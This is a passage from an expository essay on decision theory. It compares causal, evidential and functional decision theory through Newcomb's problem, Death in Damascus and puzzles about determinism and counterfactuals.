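where the sum runs over the relevant states of the world, s. Yudkowsky and Soares use this version because it is easy to formalise. They add that any version of CDT which treats the same things as independent of the act will give the same advice.

In Newcomb's problem, the agent's predisposition influences both her act and the prediction. The prediction determines the contents of box B, which together with her act determine her payoff. An evidential agent who supposes that she takes one box infers her predisposition from the act, and the prediction from her predisposition. A causal agent ignores the arrow from predisposition to act, so she doesn't infer her predisposition from her act. Only the payoff is downstream of the act, so she holds the contents of box B fixed, just as a player holds her twin's choice fixed because it isn't downstream of her own. If p is her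 probability that box B is full, taking one box is worth 1,000,000p dollars and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. If she expects to take both and is 99% confident that the predictor foresaw this, p is 0.01 and the two acts are worth $10,000 and $11,000.

The same operation handles the cases that are problems for evidential decision theory. The lesion is upstream of smoking, so smoking is worth $1,000 more whatever the probability of cancer. In XOR blackmail, let q be the trading agent's probability that there is a scandal, given that the message has arrived. Paying costs 100 + 150q million dollars and refusing costs 150q million, so the agent refuses. To get these results, a causal agent needs to know more than an evidential agent does, because probabilities alone do not determine the directions of the arrows. Pearl worked out in detail how to infer them from observation and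 experiment.

### Causation or counterfactuals?

All these rules are stated in terms of counterfactuals, or interventions that serve the same purpose, and none refers directly to causes. Hedden (2023), in *Counterfactual Decision Theory*, argues that philosophers have conflated two theories. One evaluates an act by what it would cause, and the other by what would be the case if the agent did it. He thinks the second is better and should not be called causal decision theory.

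In one of his cases, you want a window broken, and someone has already thrown a rock that will break it. If you throw yours, it will deflect the first rock and break the window itself, but you will tire your arm. You have no reason to throw, because the window would break anyway. Yet your throw would cause the result you want, so a theory that tells you to cause good results seems to favour throwing.

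Gallow replies that "cause" covers two relations. Your throw would cause the breakage in one sense, and you would have to pay for the window, but whether you throw has no influence on whether it breaks. Causal theorists have always meant influence, even if some occasionally wrote as if they meant the other relation. Hedden acknowledges that, under every version of their theory, you should not throw.

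In another of Hedden's cases, you would like a walk before dinner and cake rather than jello for dessert, which is already made. Going for a walk does not cause you to go for a walk, so Hedden suspects that the causal theory ignores the walk's value. Gallow applies Lewis's formula to the case. Let cake and a walk together be worth 4, either one alone 2, and neither 0, and let the chance of cake be one half. Walking is worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3, and staying at home is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1. The formula includes the walk's value because it evaluates the act and the hypothesis together. Hedden's remaining case, a bet on whether the laws and the initial state of the universe determine your choice, depends on what a counterfactual should hold fixed in a deterministic world.

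The history also supports Gallow. Stalnaker, Gibbard, Harper, Lewis, Sobel and Joyce all stated their theories with counterfactuals, and Skyrms accepted a counterfactual version of his. Several of them preferred the word "causal" because they wanted to include colleagues who analysed causal influence in other ways. The remaining dispute is narrower than Hedden's title suggests. He believes that acts have definite outcomes, but thinks that if some acts lack definite outcomes, some will lack definite chances too. That is a reason to prefer Sobel and Joyce's rule to Lewis's, and Joyce had already given it.

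### Death in Damascus

In Newcomb's problem, a causal agent's forecast of her own choice changes what she expects to win but never changes which act is better. Gibbard and Harper described a problem in which the forecast also changes which act is better. It is based on an old story in which a man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says he will come for the man the next day. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him and explains that he was surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

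In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the story, the agent values survival at $1,000,000, and fleeing costs her $1,000. Death decides in advance where to go by perfectly predicting where she will be.

| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Flee to Aleppo | $999,000 | −$1,000 |

An evidential agent sees that she will die either way and stays, which saves $1,000. A causal agent holds Death's location fixed. Let x be her probability of staying. Because Death predicts perfectly, x is also her probability that he is in Damascus. Staying is worth 1,000,000(1 − x) dollars and fleeing is worth 1,000,000x − 1,000. If she is 90 percent sure that she will stay, staying is worth $100,000 and fleeing $899,000, so she should flee. If she is 90 percent sure that she will flee, fleeing is worth $99,000 and staying $900,000, so she should stay.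 Neither act is ratifiable, because each is worth less than the other once she expects to take it.

Fusco, in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, identifies a general fact behind this. Once an agent has updated on the information that she does an act, her probability for "if I did it, this would result" equals the ordinary conditional probability of the result given the act, because when an act is actual, the closest world in which she does it is the actual one. Causal and evidential decision theory therefore assign the same value to the act she is certain she will do, though they can differ about the alternative. If she is certain that she will stay, both value staying at $0, but causal decision theory values fleeing at $999,000 and evidential decision theory values it at −$1,000.

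Yudkowsky and Soares list four things a causal agent might do. She could keep believing that she will stay while she rides to Aleppo. She could go on revising her forecast until Death arrives. She could give up after a few rounds and act on whatever she then believes. Or she could look for a forecast that does not undermine itself, which is what Joyce and the philosopher Frank Arntzenius recommend.

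Joyce argues that an agent should not act on her first calculation, because its result is itself evidence. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, go through the steps. Suppose she starts out 90 percent sure that she will stay. She calculates that fleeing is better. She regards herself as rational, so she becomes more confident that she will flee, and therefore more confident that Death is in Aleppo. This makes fleeing less attractive, and she calculates again. At x = 0.9, fleeing is ahead by $799,000, and at x = 0.7 by $399,000. If she never jumps straight to certainty and keeps adjusting in the right way, she stops where neither act is ahead:

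1,000,000(1 − x) = 1,000,000x − 1,000

which gives x = 1,001,000 / 2,000,000 = 0.5005. She is then 50.05 percent sure that she will stay and 49.95 percent sure that she will flee, and she values each act at $499,500.

Arntzenius thinks the theory governs only what she should believe about her choice, not which act is rational. Joyce holds that at the resting point she may take either act, or let a coin of any bias decide. Soares and Levinstein assume that she uses a mental coin whose bias matches her forecast, and that Death can predict how it will land but she cannot. She then dies every time, and because she flees 49.95 percent of the time, she also loses $499.50 on average. An agent who always stays dies too, but loses no money.

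Joyce's account is more persuasive where nobody is making predictions. In his Murder Lesion case, you have a gun trained on a despot. One person in five has a brain lesion that makes them more likely to shoot but ruins their aim. Eighty percent of people with the lesion shoot, and they always miss, while 10 percent of people without it shoot, and they always hit. Soares and Levinstein put the value of shooting at −30 if you have the lesion and 10 if you don't, and of not shooting at 0. With a 20 percent probability of the lesion, shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, so you initially favour it. But two thirds of the people who shoot have the lesion, and if you were sure that you would shoot, the same calculation would give about −17. Acting on the first result would mean ignoring the evidence that your inclination to shoot gives you about whether you have the lesion. If you keep revising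 your probabilities, you stop when your probability of having the lesion is 0.25, which corresponds to a 32 percent probability of shooting.

### The offer of a random coin

Ahmed, who defends the evidential theory, devised a sharper test. Before the agent leaves, someone offers her a truly random coin for $1. If she buys it, she will stay on heads and flee on tails. Death can predict whether she buys the coin but can predict how it lands no better than chance, so buying it raises her chance of survival from zero to one half.

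A causal agent refuses. She reasons that buying the coin does not move Death, and that it merely commits her to staying half the time and fleeing half the time. The coin is therefore worth the average of the two acts, less its price:

½ × 1,000,000(1 − x) + ½ × (1,000,000x − 1,000) − 1 = $499,499

The x cancels, so this figure doesn't depend on her forecast. The values of staying and fleeing always add up to $999,000, so the better of them is always worth at least $499,500. At the resting point, the coin is worth less than the better act by exactly its price, and anywhere else the gap is larger. Yudkowsky and Soares say she would value the coin toss at $500,500, but that is the value of fleeing at the resting point before subtracting its $1,000 cost. Soares and Levinstein avoid this complication by making life worth $1,000 and fleeing free. In their version the coin is worth $499 and the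 better of the two other acts is worth at least $500, so the verdict is the same.

Her estimate for the coin is correct. Wherever Death is waiting, a buyer survives half the time, pays for the journey half the time and always spends a dollar on the coin, which comes to $499,499 on average. If she makes a mistake, it is in comparing the coin with values of about $499,500 each for staying and fleeing, although she knows that she will get $0 if she stays and lose $1,000 if she flees. An evidential agent compares the coin with $0 and −$1,000 instead, and so would pay up to $499,500 for it.

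A causal theorist can answer that the high values are accurate. Death is already in one of the two cities, and being in the other would save the agent. The coin only picks between the same two cities. All of this is true on the causal reading of "would", but she can't use it, since she knows that whichever city she picks without the coin will be the wrong one. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the problem to her hypotheticals, in which a perfect predictor is wrong about this one choice.

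Soares and Levinstein concede that some other version of CDT might recommend the coin, so they add a case that does not depend on how an agent settles an unstable choice. Life is worth $1,000 to the agent, and travelling between the two cities is free. She can instead pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If she dies there, she first talks with the gods, which is worth $1,501 to her.

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
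|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Each city is better than the mountain in every column, so climbing is dominated when Death's location is held fixed. A causal agent therefore chooses a city, where Death meets her and she gets nothing. An agent who climbs meets Death on the mountain and gets $500. Joyce's and Arntzenius's methods cannot help here, because no forecast of her own choice would make climbing look best to a causal agent. The causal theorist has to say that the climber chose badly, because she would have had $1,000 if she had stayed in Damascus.

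## What to hold fixed when the laws are deterministic

A causal agent holds fixed whatever her act does not cause, such as the contents of a box or the city where Death is waiting. She cannot affect the distant past or the laws of nature either, so it seems she should hold those fixed too. But if the laws are deterministic, they and the complete state of the world at any past time together entail everything that happens afterwards, including her act. So when she supposes that she acts differently, she must also suppose that the past was different or that a law was broken, or else accept a contradiction.

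Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, sets out the puzzle with a woman who reads a sentence without blinking. Three assumptions look obvious: if she had blinked, the distant past would have been the same; if she had blinked, the laws would have been the same; and whatever follows from things that would have been true would itself have been true. But in a deterministic world, the distant past and the laws together entail that she did not blink. The assumptions therefore imply that if she had blinked, she would not have blinked. To avoid this absurdity, we have to give up one of them.

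The puzzle shows that an agent can control neither the past nor the laws and yet control something they together entail. The facts outside her causal control are therefore not closed under logical consequence, so the instruction "hold fixed what the act does not cause" is incomplete. Dorr notes that a decision theory that held both the initial conditions and the laws fixed could not usefully guide an agent in a deterministic world, because only one of her acts would be consistent with them.

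### Small miracles and small differences

On Lewis's account, the closest world where the woman blinks matches ours exactly until just before the blink. Then a small exception to our laws occurs, probably somewhere in her brain, and afterwards events follow our laws again. Philosophers call the exception a miracle, though it breaks only our laws, not those of the world where it happens.

He considered keeping the laws and changing the past instead, but doubted that it would work. Small differences tend to grow, so he found it hard to imagine two deterministic worlds like ours staying nearly alike for long. Dorr replies that this sensitivity helps. In our best deterministic theories, states that start close enough together stay as close as we like for any finite time. So there are worlds that obey our laws and match our history almost perfectly up to a given moment. Small differences then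 grow quickly, so these worlds soon diverge. If someone spins a roulette wheel at that moment, each number comes up in some of them, and in some of them the woman blinks. On this account, if she had blinked, the past would have been different all the way back, but only in microscopic details.

Some suppositions need larger changes. For a comet to have hit Washington yesterday, it would have had to be on a different path for weeks or years. To keep the history of the Earth as it was, Dorr may need a series of improbable accidents that stop astronomers from seeing the comet. He also has to accept that the distant past depends counterfactually on what people do now. He denies that this dependence is causation, and he points out that Lewis needs the same distinction for the short period between the miracle and the act.

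His main argument for holding the laws fixed uses the example of Frank, a philosopher of physics who has spent his career defending a deterministic law, L. The law is true, but his opponent Nancy thinks it has exceptions. Lewis's account implausibly implies that if someone had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern, L would have been false and Frank would have devoted his career to a mistake.

A parallel argument for holding the past fixed would need someone whose career rests on an exact microscopic description of the early universe, which no human could state. The closest example is Lavinia, who has staked her career on the claim that the early universe, together with L, entails that there is no glass on this lectern. If someone had put a glass there, she would have been wrong, but this is much less surprising. The contrast depends on the laws being simple and the early universe complicated.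 Dorr accepts that if there are worlds with complicated laws and a simple early universe, perhaps we should hold the past fixed there.

### Betting on the Laws

Arif Ahmed had already shown that miracles create a problem for decision theory. In his example Betting on the Laws, an agent is almost certain that L, a deterministic system of laws, is true, and she must choose between two bets. She is sure that her choice has no effect on whether L is true.

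| | L is true | L is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet B1 | $1 | $0 |
| Bet B2 | $0 | $1 |

She should obviously take B1. McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, shows why a causal agent who believes in miracles may take B2 instead. There are three possibilities:

1. L is true and she takes B1, so she wins. In the closest world where she takes B2, the past is the same, so a miracle has occurred and L is false. B2 would therefore have won as well.
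2. L is true and she takes B2, so she loses. In the closest world where she takes B1, a miracle has made L false, so B1 would have lost too.
3. L is false, and would be false whichever bet she took. B2 would win and B1 would lose.

B2 would therefore win whenever B1 would, and also in the third case. Suppose she is 99 percent sure of L, her probability of taking B1 is x, and her choice is no evidence about L. B1 is then worth 0.99x dollars and B2 is worth 0.99x + 0.01, which is one cent more whatever x is. So she bets against L, even though she is almost sure that it is a law. If she gave the third case probability zero, the bets would tie and she could take either.

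Frank and Nancy face a similar problem in everyday decisions if they care most about not having devoted their careers to a mistake. Dorr imagines that Frank habitually buys ten lottery tickets when he leaves the house. If Frank expects to buy them again, he thinks not buying them would make L false, so he should buy them. Nancy wants L to be false, so once Frank has convinced her that it is true, she always prefers the act she least expects to do and can never settle on anything.

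If the agent keeps the laws fixed instead, as Dorr recommends, L has the same probability whichever bet she takes. B1 is then worth 99 cents and B2 one cent.

### Betting on the Past

In Ahmed's other case, Betting on the Past, H is a proposition about the exact state of the world at some time long ago. The agent is again almost certain of L, and she knows that H and L together entail that she takes bet B3, while not-H and L together entail that she takes B4.

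| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet B3 | $1 | −$10 |
| Bet B4 | $10 | −$1 |

If she takes B3, H is almost certainly true and she wins $1. If she takes B4, H is almost certainly false and she loses $1, so B3 looks clearly better.

A causal agent who holds the past fixed refuses B3. If h is her probability for H, B3 is worth h − 10(1 − h) = 11h − 10 dollars, and B4 is worth 10h − (1 − h) = 11h − 1 dollars. B4 is worth $9 more for every value of h, so she takes it and almost certainly loses a dollar. She wins the $10 only if H is true and she takes B4, which requires L to be false.

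Causal theorists disagree about whether this is a mistake. Some accept B4 because the argument for it has the same form as the argument for taking two boxes in Newcomb's problem. McNamara agrees with the philosopher Boris Kment that B4 is self-undermining, like a bet that you will not take that very bet.

Dorr's account favours B3. If the agent took B4, L would still hold, so H would be false and she would lose $1. Dorr can still recommend taking both boxes in the usual Newcomb's problem, because the contents of a box are the kind of large-scale fact he holds fixed. His advice differs from Lewis's when the prize depends directly on microscopic details of the past.

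### Elga's impossibility proof

Lewis's account gives the wrong answer about the laws, and Dorr's requires giving up a dominance argument that many causal theorists want to keep. Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that no theory in a very broad class, which he calls suppositional, can avoid both outcomes. In these theories, an act's value is its expected utility under the probabilities that the agent gets by supposing that she does it. She may use any method of supposing, including conditioning, imaging and weighting by dependency hypotheses.

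In his version, the agent is more than 50 percent sure of L, and her two acts are raising her hand and keeping it down. H now says that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with L, entails that she raises it. She considers two decision problems with the same probabilities:

- In the bet on the laws, raising her hand pays 1 if L is true, and keeping it down pays 1 if L is false.
- In the matched Newcomb problem, she gets a large prize M if H is true, and a small prize T if she keeps her hand down.

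Keeping her hand down is like taking two boxes in the Newcomb problem, since it adds T whether or not H is true. The table shows the probabilities she assigns when she supposes each act. Two entries are zero because L rules out those combinations.

| | H and L | H, not L | L, not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppose hand raised | a | b | 0 | c |
| Suppose hand down | 0 | d | e | f |

To bet on L, she must think that L is more likely to be true if she raises her hand than it is to be false if she keeps it down:

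a > d + f

To take the equivalent of two boxes, she must value keeping her hand down more highly:

M(a + b) < Md + T

This has to hold for all positive prizes, even when T is much smaller than M, so a + b ≤ d, which means a ≤ d − b. Combining this with the bet on the laws gives d + f < d − b, so f + b < 0. Probabilities cannot be negative, so no suppositional theory gives both answers.

In a footnote, Elga gives a shorter proof that needs only one decision problem. Suppose the agent is 90 percent sure of L and wants both L and H to keep their probabilities whichever act she supposes. If she supposes she raises her hand, L can be true only if H is, so H must have a probability of at least 90 percent. If she supposes she keeps it down, L can be true only if H is false, so H must have a probability of at most 10 percent. The same conflict arises whenever she is more than 50 percent sure of L.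 She must either let her act change the probability of the past or of the laws, or ignore the fact that the two together entail her act.

Elga is a causal theorist, and he doesn't say which demand to give up. An evidential agent has no difficulty, since she bets on L and takes only one box. Ahmed uses his cases to argue for evidential decision theory.

### Ignoring outcomes that would break the laws

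Joyce defends the causal theory by arguing that these cases are not real decisions. On his view, if every state in a decision table entails a single act, the agent is only working out what she will do, not choosing. In *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (2020), Sandgren and Williamson reply with a case in which each state rules out one act and leaves two open.

| | P (rules out A1) | Q (rules out A2) | R (rules out A3) |
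|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| A3 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Here the agent has a real choice whichever state is actual. A1 looks attractive if P is likely, but she cannot do A1 if P is true, so she can never get the 100. A useful theory ought to imply that she should not choose A1.

Sandgren and Williamson therefore add two steps to Lewis's rule. For each act, the agent identifies the dependency hypotheses under which that act would break the laws. For that act only, she conditions on those hypotheses being false, and then calculates its expected utility as usual. In the example, A1 is worth 0, while A2 and A3 are each worth 10. In Betting on the Past, if she is certain of L, B3 is worth $1 and B4 is worth −$1, so she takes B3.

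In another of their examples, Simone is 99 percent sure of a proposition about the past, and she knows that if it is true, the laws determine that she will not bet on it. Betting would win her a car worth $10,000 if the proposition is true and lose her $10 if it is false. On Lewis's rule, betting is initially worth 0.99 × 10,000 − 0.01 × 10 = $9,899.90. On the revised rule, it is worth −$10, because she could win the car only by breaking the laws.

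Under the revised rule, an agent still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. If she believes in determinism, she knows that one of her acts would break the laws, but she doesn't know which, so she has no outcome to ignore. Sandgren and Williamson say that the theory remains causal because the agent ignores outcomes that she cannot lawfully bring about, not outcomes that her act would be evidence against.

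It is hard to decide how sure the agent must be that an outcome would break the laws before she ignores it. If she must be certain, then in Ahmed's case a drop from certainty to 99 percent confidence in L moves her from B3 back to B4. If high confidence is enough, she needs a threshold, and any threshold looks arbitrary. Sandgren and Williamson do not choose between these options, and Elga notes that they do not intend the rule to handle Betting on the Laws on its own.

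In Elga's rough summary of Kment's proposal, the agent evaluates each act by first conditioning on the claim that the act is compatible with every truth outside her causal influence. She does not need to know which outcomes would break the laws. If she is certain of L, B3 is compatible with those truths only if H is true, and B4 only if H is false, so she values B3 at $1 and B4 at −$1. However, the rule as summarized seems to agree with the evidential theory too often when the agent is certain of determinism. An act is then compatible with the past and the laws only if she actually does it, so conditioning on its compatibility is the same as conditioning on the act. She would therefore follow the evidential theory in every decision, and would take one box in Newcomb's problem.

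### Keeping both the past and the laws

Gallow evaluates his causal counterfactuals with a causal model, without miracles or backtracking. The act influences neither the past nor the laws, so both stay as they are. The agent can therefore say that L would be true whichever bet she took, and that the past would be the same whatever she did.

Dorr's argument implies that Gallow must then deny that everything entailed by what would have been true would also have been true. On this view, if the woman had blinked, the past and the laws would have been the same, although together they entail that she did not blink. Elga's shorter proof shows that no ordinary probability distribution over possible worlds can describe what the agent supposes, so the agent needs another way to calculate expected utility. Elga raises a similar concern about proposals by Wolfgang Schwarz and others that use impossible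 worlds. He thinks their appeal depends on whether someone can supply new foundations for them.

### Letting the question decide

McNamara still uses possible worlds and lets the context determine what to hold fixed. He starts from an example about a coin whose fall is not determined in advance. You decline a bet on heads while the coin is in the air, and it lands heads. Most people agree that you would have won if you had accepted. They hold fixed how the coin landed, even though it landed after you declined, because your answer had no effect on it. They would not hold this fixed if they were supposing that someone had tossed a different coin.

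On his account, a decision raises a question whose answer must be the same in the actual world and in the closest world where the agent performs a different act. The possible answers must be causally independent of her acts and compatible with each of them. The answer and her act must together determine what she gets. In Betting on the Laws, the question is whether L is true, so she takes B1. In Newcomb's problem, the question is how much money is in the opaque box, so she takes both boxes.

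Betting on the Past raises two suitable questions. The first is whether H is true, and this question favours B4. The second is whether L is true and, if not, whether H is. The second question gives a different table for the same bets.

| | L | H, not L | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet B3 | $1 | $1 | −$10 |
| Bet B4 | −$1 | $10 | −$1 |

B4 no longer dominates. She cannot hold fixed the answers to both questions, because "H and L" is incompatible with B4. McNamara therefore merges the questions into the most detailed question that is coarser than both. Here that question has only one possible answer, so it doesn't restrict which worlds count as closest. He shows that in such cases the probability that an act would have a given outcome equals the conditional probability of the outcome given the act. B3 is then worth about $1 and B4 about −$1.

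The same method handles Hedden's bet on whether the past and the laws together determine that you will accept it. Hedden thinks causal theories tell you to bet against it, because you cannot influence the past or the laws. Lewis's rule may give no answer, because applying it would mean evaluating an act under a hypothesis that rules out that act. For McNamara, no question with more than one answer is compatible with both acts, so you compare a certain gain of $1 with a certain loss of $1 and accept the bet.

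Much therefore depends on which questions a decision raises. In Elga's matched Newcomb problem, the question about L is also available, so the same reasoning leads the agent to raise her hand, which is equivalent to taking one box. The distinction between that problem and the ordinary one seems hard to maintain, because if a predictor fills the opaque box exactly when H is true, both questions are available in Newcomb's problem itself. Elga considered this kind of approach and warned that it is hard to specify in general which suppositions go with which decision, especially when one choice combines a bet on the laws with a bet on the past.

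### Fusco's answer to Elga

In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco (2023) questions Elga's use of the same probabilities in both problems. As in Death in Damascus, a causal agent's deliberation can change her prediction of what she will do, and with it her other beliefs. She may therefore start both problems with the same probabilities but have different probabilities in each by the time she acts.

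Fusco illustrates this with an agent in Hoboken, New Jersey, who can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A reliable predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if he expected her to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if he expected her to go. She starts out 75 percent sure that she will stay, so staying is worth 0.75 × 10 = $7.50 and going is worth 0.25 × 15 = $3.75. On Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation, she becomes more confident that she will stay, which makes staying look even better, and she ends up certain that she will stay.

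Now suppose that a different predictor has put $20 in her bank account if he expected her to stay, and that $5 is waiting in Secaucus either way. Going is worth $5 more than staying, whatever she expects, so she becomes certain that she will go. She started both problems with the same beliefs, but by the time she acted, her beliefs in the two problems were different.

Similarly, Fusco argues, an agent who bets on the laws can become confident that she will raise her hand, and therefore that H is true. In the matched Newcomb problem, she becomes confident that she will keep it down, and therefore that H is false. Elga's two inequalities apply to different probabilities, so they do not contradict each other. If she faces both problems at once, she faces a third problem, in which each payoff is the sum of the payoffs from the first two. Keeping her hand down no longer dominates unless T is worth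 more than the bet on L, so a causal theorist is free to recommend either act.

This blocks the main proof but not the shorter one, which concerns a single set of probabilities in a single problem. Fusco accepts that L rules out the two combinations in Elga's table. She also requires that supposing an act not change the probability of anything the agent is sure the act does not influence. The agent is sure that her act influences neither H nor L, so the requirement applies to both, but it cannot hold for both while the agent is more than 50 percent sure of L.

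The conflict remains after deliberation. When the agent is almost certain that she will bet on L, betting against it looks worse only if she supposes that L would still be true if she kept her hand down, which requires a different past. When she is almost certain that she will choose the equivalent of taking two boxes, raising her hand looks worse only if she supposes that H would still be false, which requires a broken law. Fusco does not say whether the past or the laws would have been different, and thinks that an agent can decide what to do without knowing. But the two choices Fusco defends require opposite answers, and neither answer follows from facts about what the agent's act causes.

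## Varying the output of the decision function: functional decision theory

Functional decision theorists agree that facts about causes do not settle what an agent should hold fixed, and they add facts about which things in the world compute the same function. A function is a rule that assigns one output to each input, as addition does. An agent's decision function assigns an act to her beliefs, desires and observations. To build her decision hypothetical for an act, a functional agent supposes that her decision function returns that act. She then changes whatever depends on the function's output, whether or not her act causes it.

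### Two calculators, a scribe and a coincidence

Yudkowsky and Soares explain this dependence with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. If one displays 7336, an observer can be fairly sure that the other does too, although no signal passes between them. They call this relation subjunctive dependence. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both depends subjunctively on that function. The calculators may differ in design, and a risk that either malfunctions weakens the dependence but does not remove it.

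Yudkowsky (2010) argues in *Timeless Decision Theory* that a common physical cause, such as a shared factory, does not explain why two calculators show the same answer. Suppose two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, are about to multiply 678 by 987. You have inspected every transistor in both, so learning more about the factory would tell you nothing new. You know the answer is either 669186 or 669168 but have not worked out which, so you give each number a probability of one half. If knowing the full physical state of the machines made their displays independent for you, you would give a probability of only one quarter to both showing 669186. Instead you give it one half, and you would pay almost nothing for a bet that the displays will differ.

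Yudkowsky therefore adds a node for the product to the graph, with an arrow to each display. The node represents something you don't know, and you treat it in your reasoning as an unobserved common cause. He does not claim that an abstract number physically affects the calculators.

Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. Suppose a scribe watches a calculator in Paris and copies down what it displays. If it had displayed something else, she would have written something else. Correlation alone is not enough for subjunctive dependence. If the Paris calculator is pink and one in Tokyo happens to be pink too, neither colour depends on the other. Had someone painted the Paris calculator green, its Tokyo counterpart would have stayed pink.

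A predictor resembles the second calculator. It builds a representation of the agent, perhaps a mental model or a computer simulation, and uses it to predict her act. If the representation is accurate, the prediction matches her act for the same reason that the two calculators' displays match.

### Where the idea came from

Several people arrived at similar ideas separately. The computer scientist Gary Drescher discussed a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes in *Good and Real* (2006). In August 2009, Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* asked readers to imagine being a program S that must return some output on an input X. If S returns Y, every program that calls S on X receives Y, as does any program that uses a different but logically equivalent routine. Dai treated the physical world as a program that runs S in one or more places, and had S choose the output with the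 best consequences for the whole program. This proposal became known as updateless decision theory.

In the same month, Yudkowsky summarised his own theory in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*: "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement". He used a graph like Pearl's with extra nodes for the outputs of computations, whereas Dai left the consequences of each output to an unspecified "mathematical intuition". FDT combines Yudkowsky's graph with Dai's treatment of observations. The LessWrong page *updateless decision theory* quotes a remark by Soares that Dai does not endorse the graph and hopes instead for a method based on conditioning.

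In 2012, the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argued from within causal decision theory that causal theorists should take one box too. According to *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026), Spohn holds that the agent made her decision before the prediction, even if she had never considered the question, because considering it only reveals a view she already held. Neal objects that people can reconsider a view and reach a quite different conclusion. FDT does not need the decision to come before the prediction. A function's output is not an event and has no date, so Soares and Levinstein can say that a prediction depends on it even if the predictor made the prediction before the agent was born.

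### The formula and its steps

Let F(x) be the output of the agent's decision function when she has observed x. She should choose the act a that maximises

Σ P(o | do(F(x) = a)) · U(o)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o. The operator "do" is Pearl's intervention, which a causal agent applies to her physical act. A functional agent follows these steps:

1. She draws a graph with a node for each relevant variable, including F(x). Arrows lead from F(x) to her act and to anything else that depends on the function's output, such as a twin's choice or a prediction.
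2. For each available act a, she sets F(x) to a by hand.
3. She recomputes everything downstream of F(x) and leaves the rest alone.
4. She calculates the expected utility of each resulting hypothetical and takes the act with the highest.

Soares and Levinstein summarize this as "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action." They add that the theory still recommends acts. Under it, the agent does not choose which algorithm to have.

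The formula takes the graph as given. Pearl showed how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for logical arrows, and Yudkowsky and Soares call this gap perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. The formula also requires the agent to suppose a mathematical falsehood, that F(x) equals something it does not equal.

### A node for the agent's own function

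F(x) seems circular. The function's output depends on the agent's beliefs and her graph, and the graph contains a node for that very output.

She can put the node in the graph without knowing its value, just as you could draw a node for 678 × 987 before multiplying. She may assign probabilities to what her function will return, but they do not affect her choice, because intervening on the node replaces them.

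Another worry is that the graph would have to contain a complete copy of itself, which would contain another copy, and so on forever. The logician Stephen Kleene removed this worry in 1938 by proving that a program can refer to its own full text without storing a full copy. The technique, called quining, also works in English, as in this pair of sentences: Write the next sentence twice, the second time in quotation marks. "Write the next sentence twice, the second time in quotation marks." Anyone who obeys the instruction writes out the whole pair, although the pair contains only one quoted sentence. The label on the agent's node can refer to the whole model in the same way.

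Yudkowsky also distinguishes algorithms from computations. Multiplication is an algorithm, whose output varies with its input, while 678 × 987 is a computation, which has the same output wherever anyone does it. Similarly, F is an algorithm, and F(x) is a computation for each particular x. An agent who could make either of two observations therefore needs two nodes.

### Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus

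In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, the agent observes nothing relevant, so one node, F, is enough. One arrow leads from F to her act and another to the prediction, which determines the contents of box B. When she sets F to "one box", her act matches it, and the prediction does too with probability 0.99. When she sets F to "both boxes", box B is probably empty. She therefore calculates the same expected payoffs as the evidential agent, $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both, and takes one box.

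Unlike the evidential agent, she can also evaluate an act that she is certain she won't take. In the cosmic ray problem, the ray does not depend on her function's output, so its probability stays tiny whichever output she supposes. Returning "take the $100" is therefore worth about $100 and returning "take the $1" about $1, whatever she expected to do.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider the objection that an agent who knows she follows FDT should take both boxes, since she is nearly certain that she will take one box and therefore about 99 percent sure that box B is full. A causal agent would take both, because she remains 99 percent sure that box B is full when she supposes taking both. The functional agent supposes that F returned "both boxes", and under that supposition the prediction changes too. She thinks that a good predictor of F would have reached a different answer if F had a different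 output, which does not require a signal to travel back to the predictor.

The same reasoning resolves Death in Damascus, because Death's location also depends on the output of her decision function. She supposes that Death will meet her in whichever city her function returns, so she stays and saves the cost of the journey. She buys the truly random coin, because her alternative is certain death. She also climbs Mount Olympus, because meeting Death there is worth $500, compared with nothing in a city.

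### Why the smoking lesion needs a different graph

When Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem, he challenged one-boxers to say how it differs from cases in which an inherited condition causes both an act and a disease. For an evidential or causal agent, the smoking lesion is the same problem with the graph relabelled, so that the predisposition becomes the lesion, the prediction becomes the cancer and the empty box becomes death. A functional agent needs a different graph for each problem. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from her function to the prediction, because the predictor works out what the function will return. No such computation produces the cancer, so her graph for the smoking lesion has no arrow from the function to the cancer.

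Yudkowsky tests this difference in a way causal theorists can accept, by asking whether an agent would commit to a choice in advance if she could. A causal agent would commit to taking one box before the predictor examines her, because the commitment would cause the predictor to fill box B. She would have no reason to commit to not smoking, because that would not affect the disease. The two problems therefore differ by causal standards too, although the test does not show that she should take one box if she has made no commitment.

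Yudkowsky and Soares have to add detail to the smoking lesion problem before applying FDT to it. The lesion changes what the agent wants, which is an input to her decision function, so they use two nodes for the function's output. F₁ is the output when she likes smoking and values it at $1,000, and F₂ is the output when she slightly dislikes it and values it at −$1. Her act follows F₁ if she has the lesion and F₂ if she does not, and she cannot tell which one she is computing.

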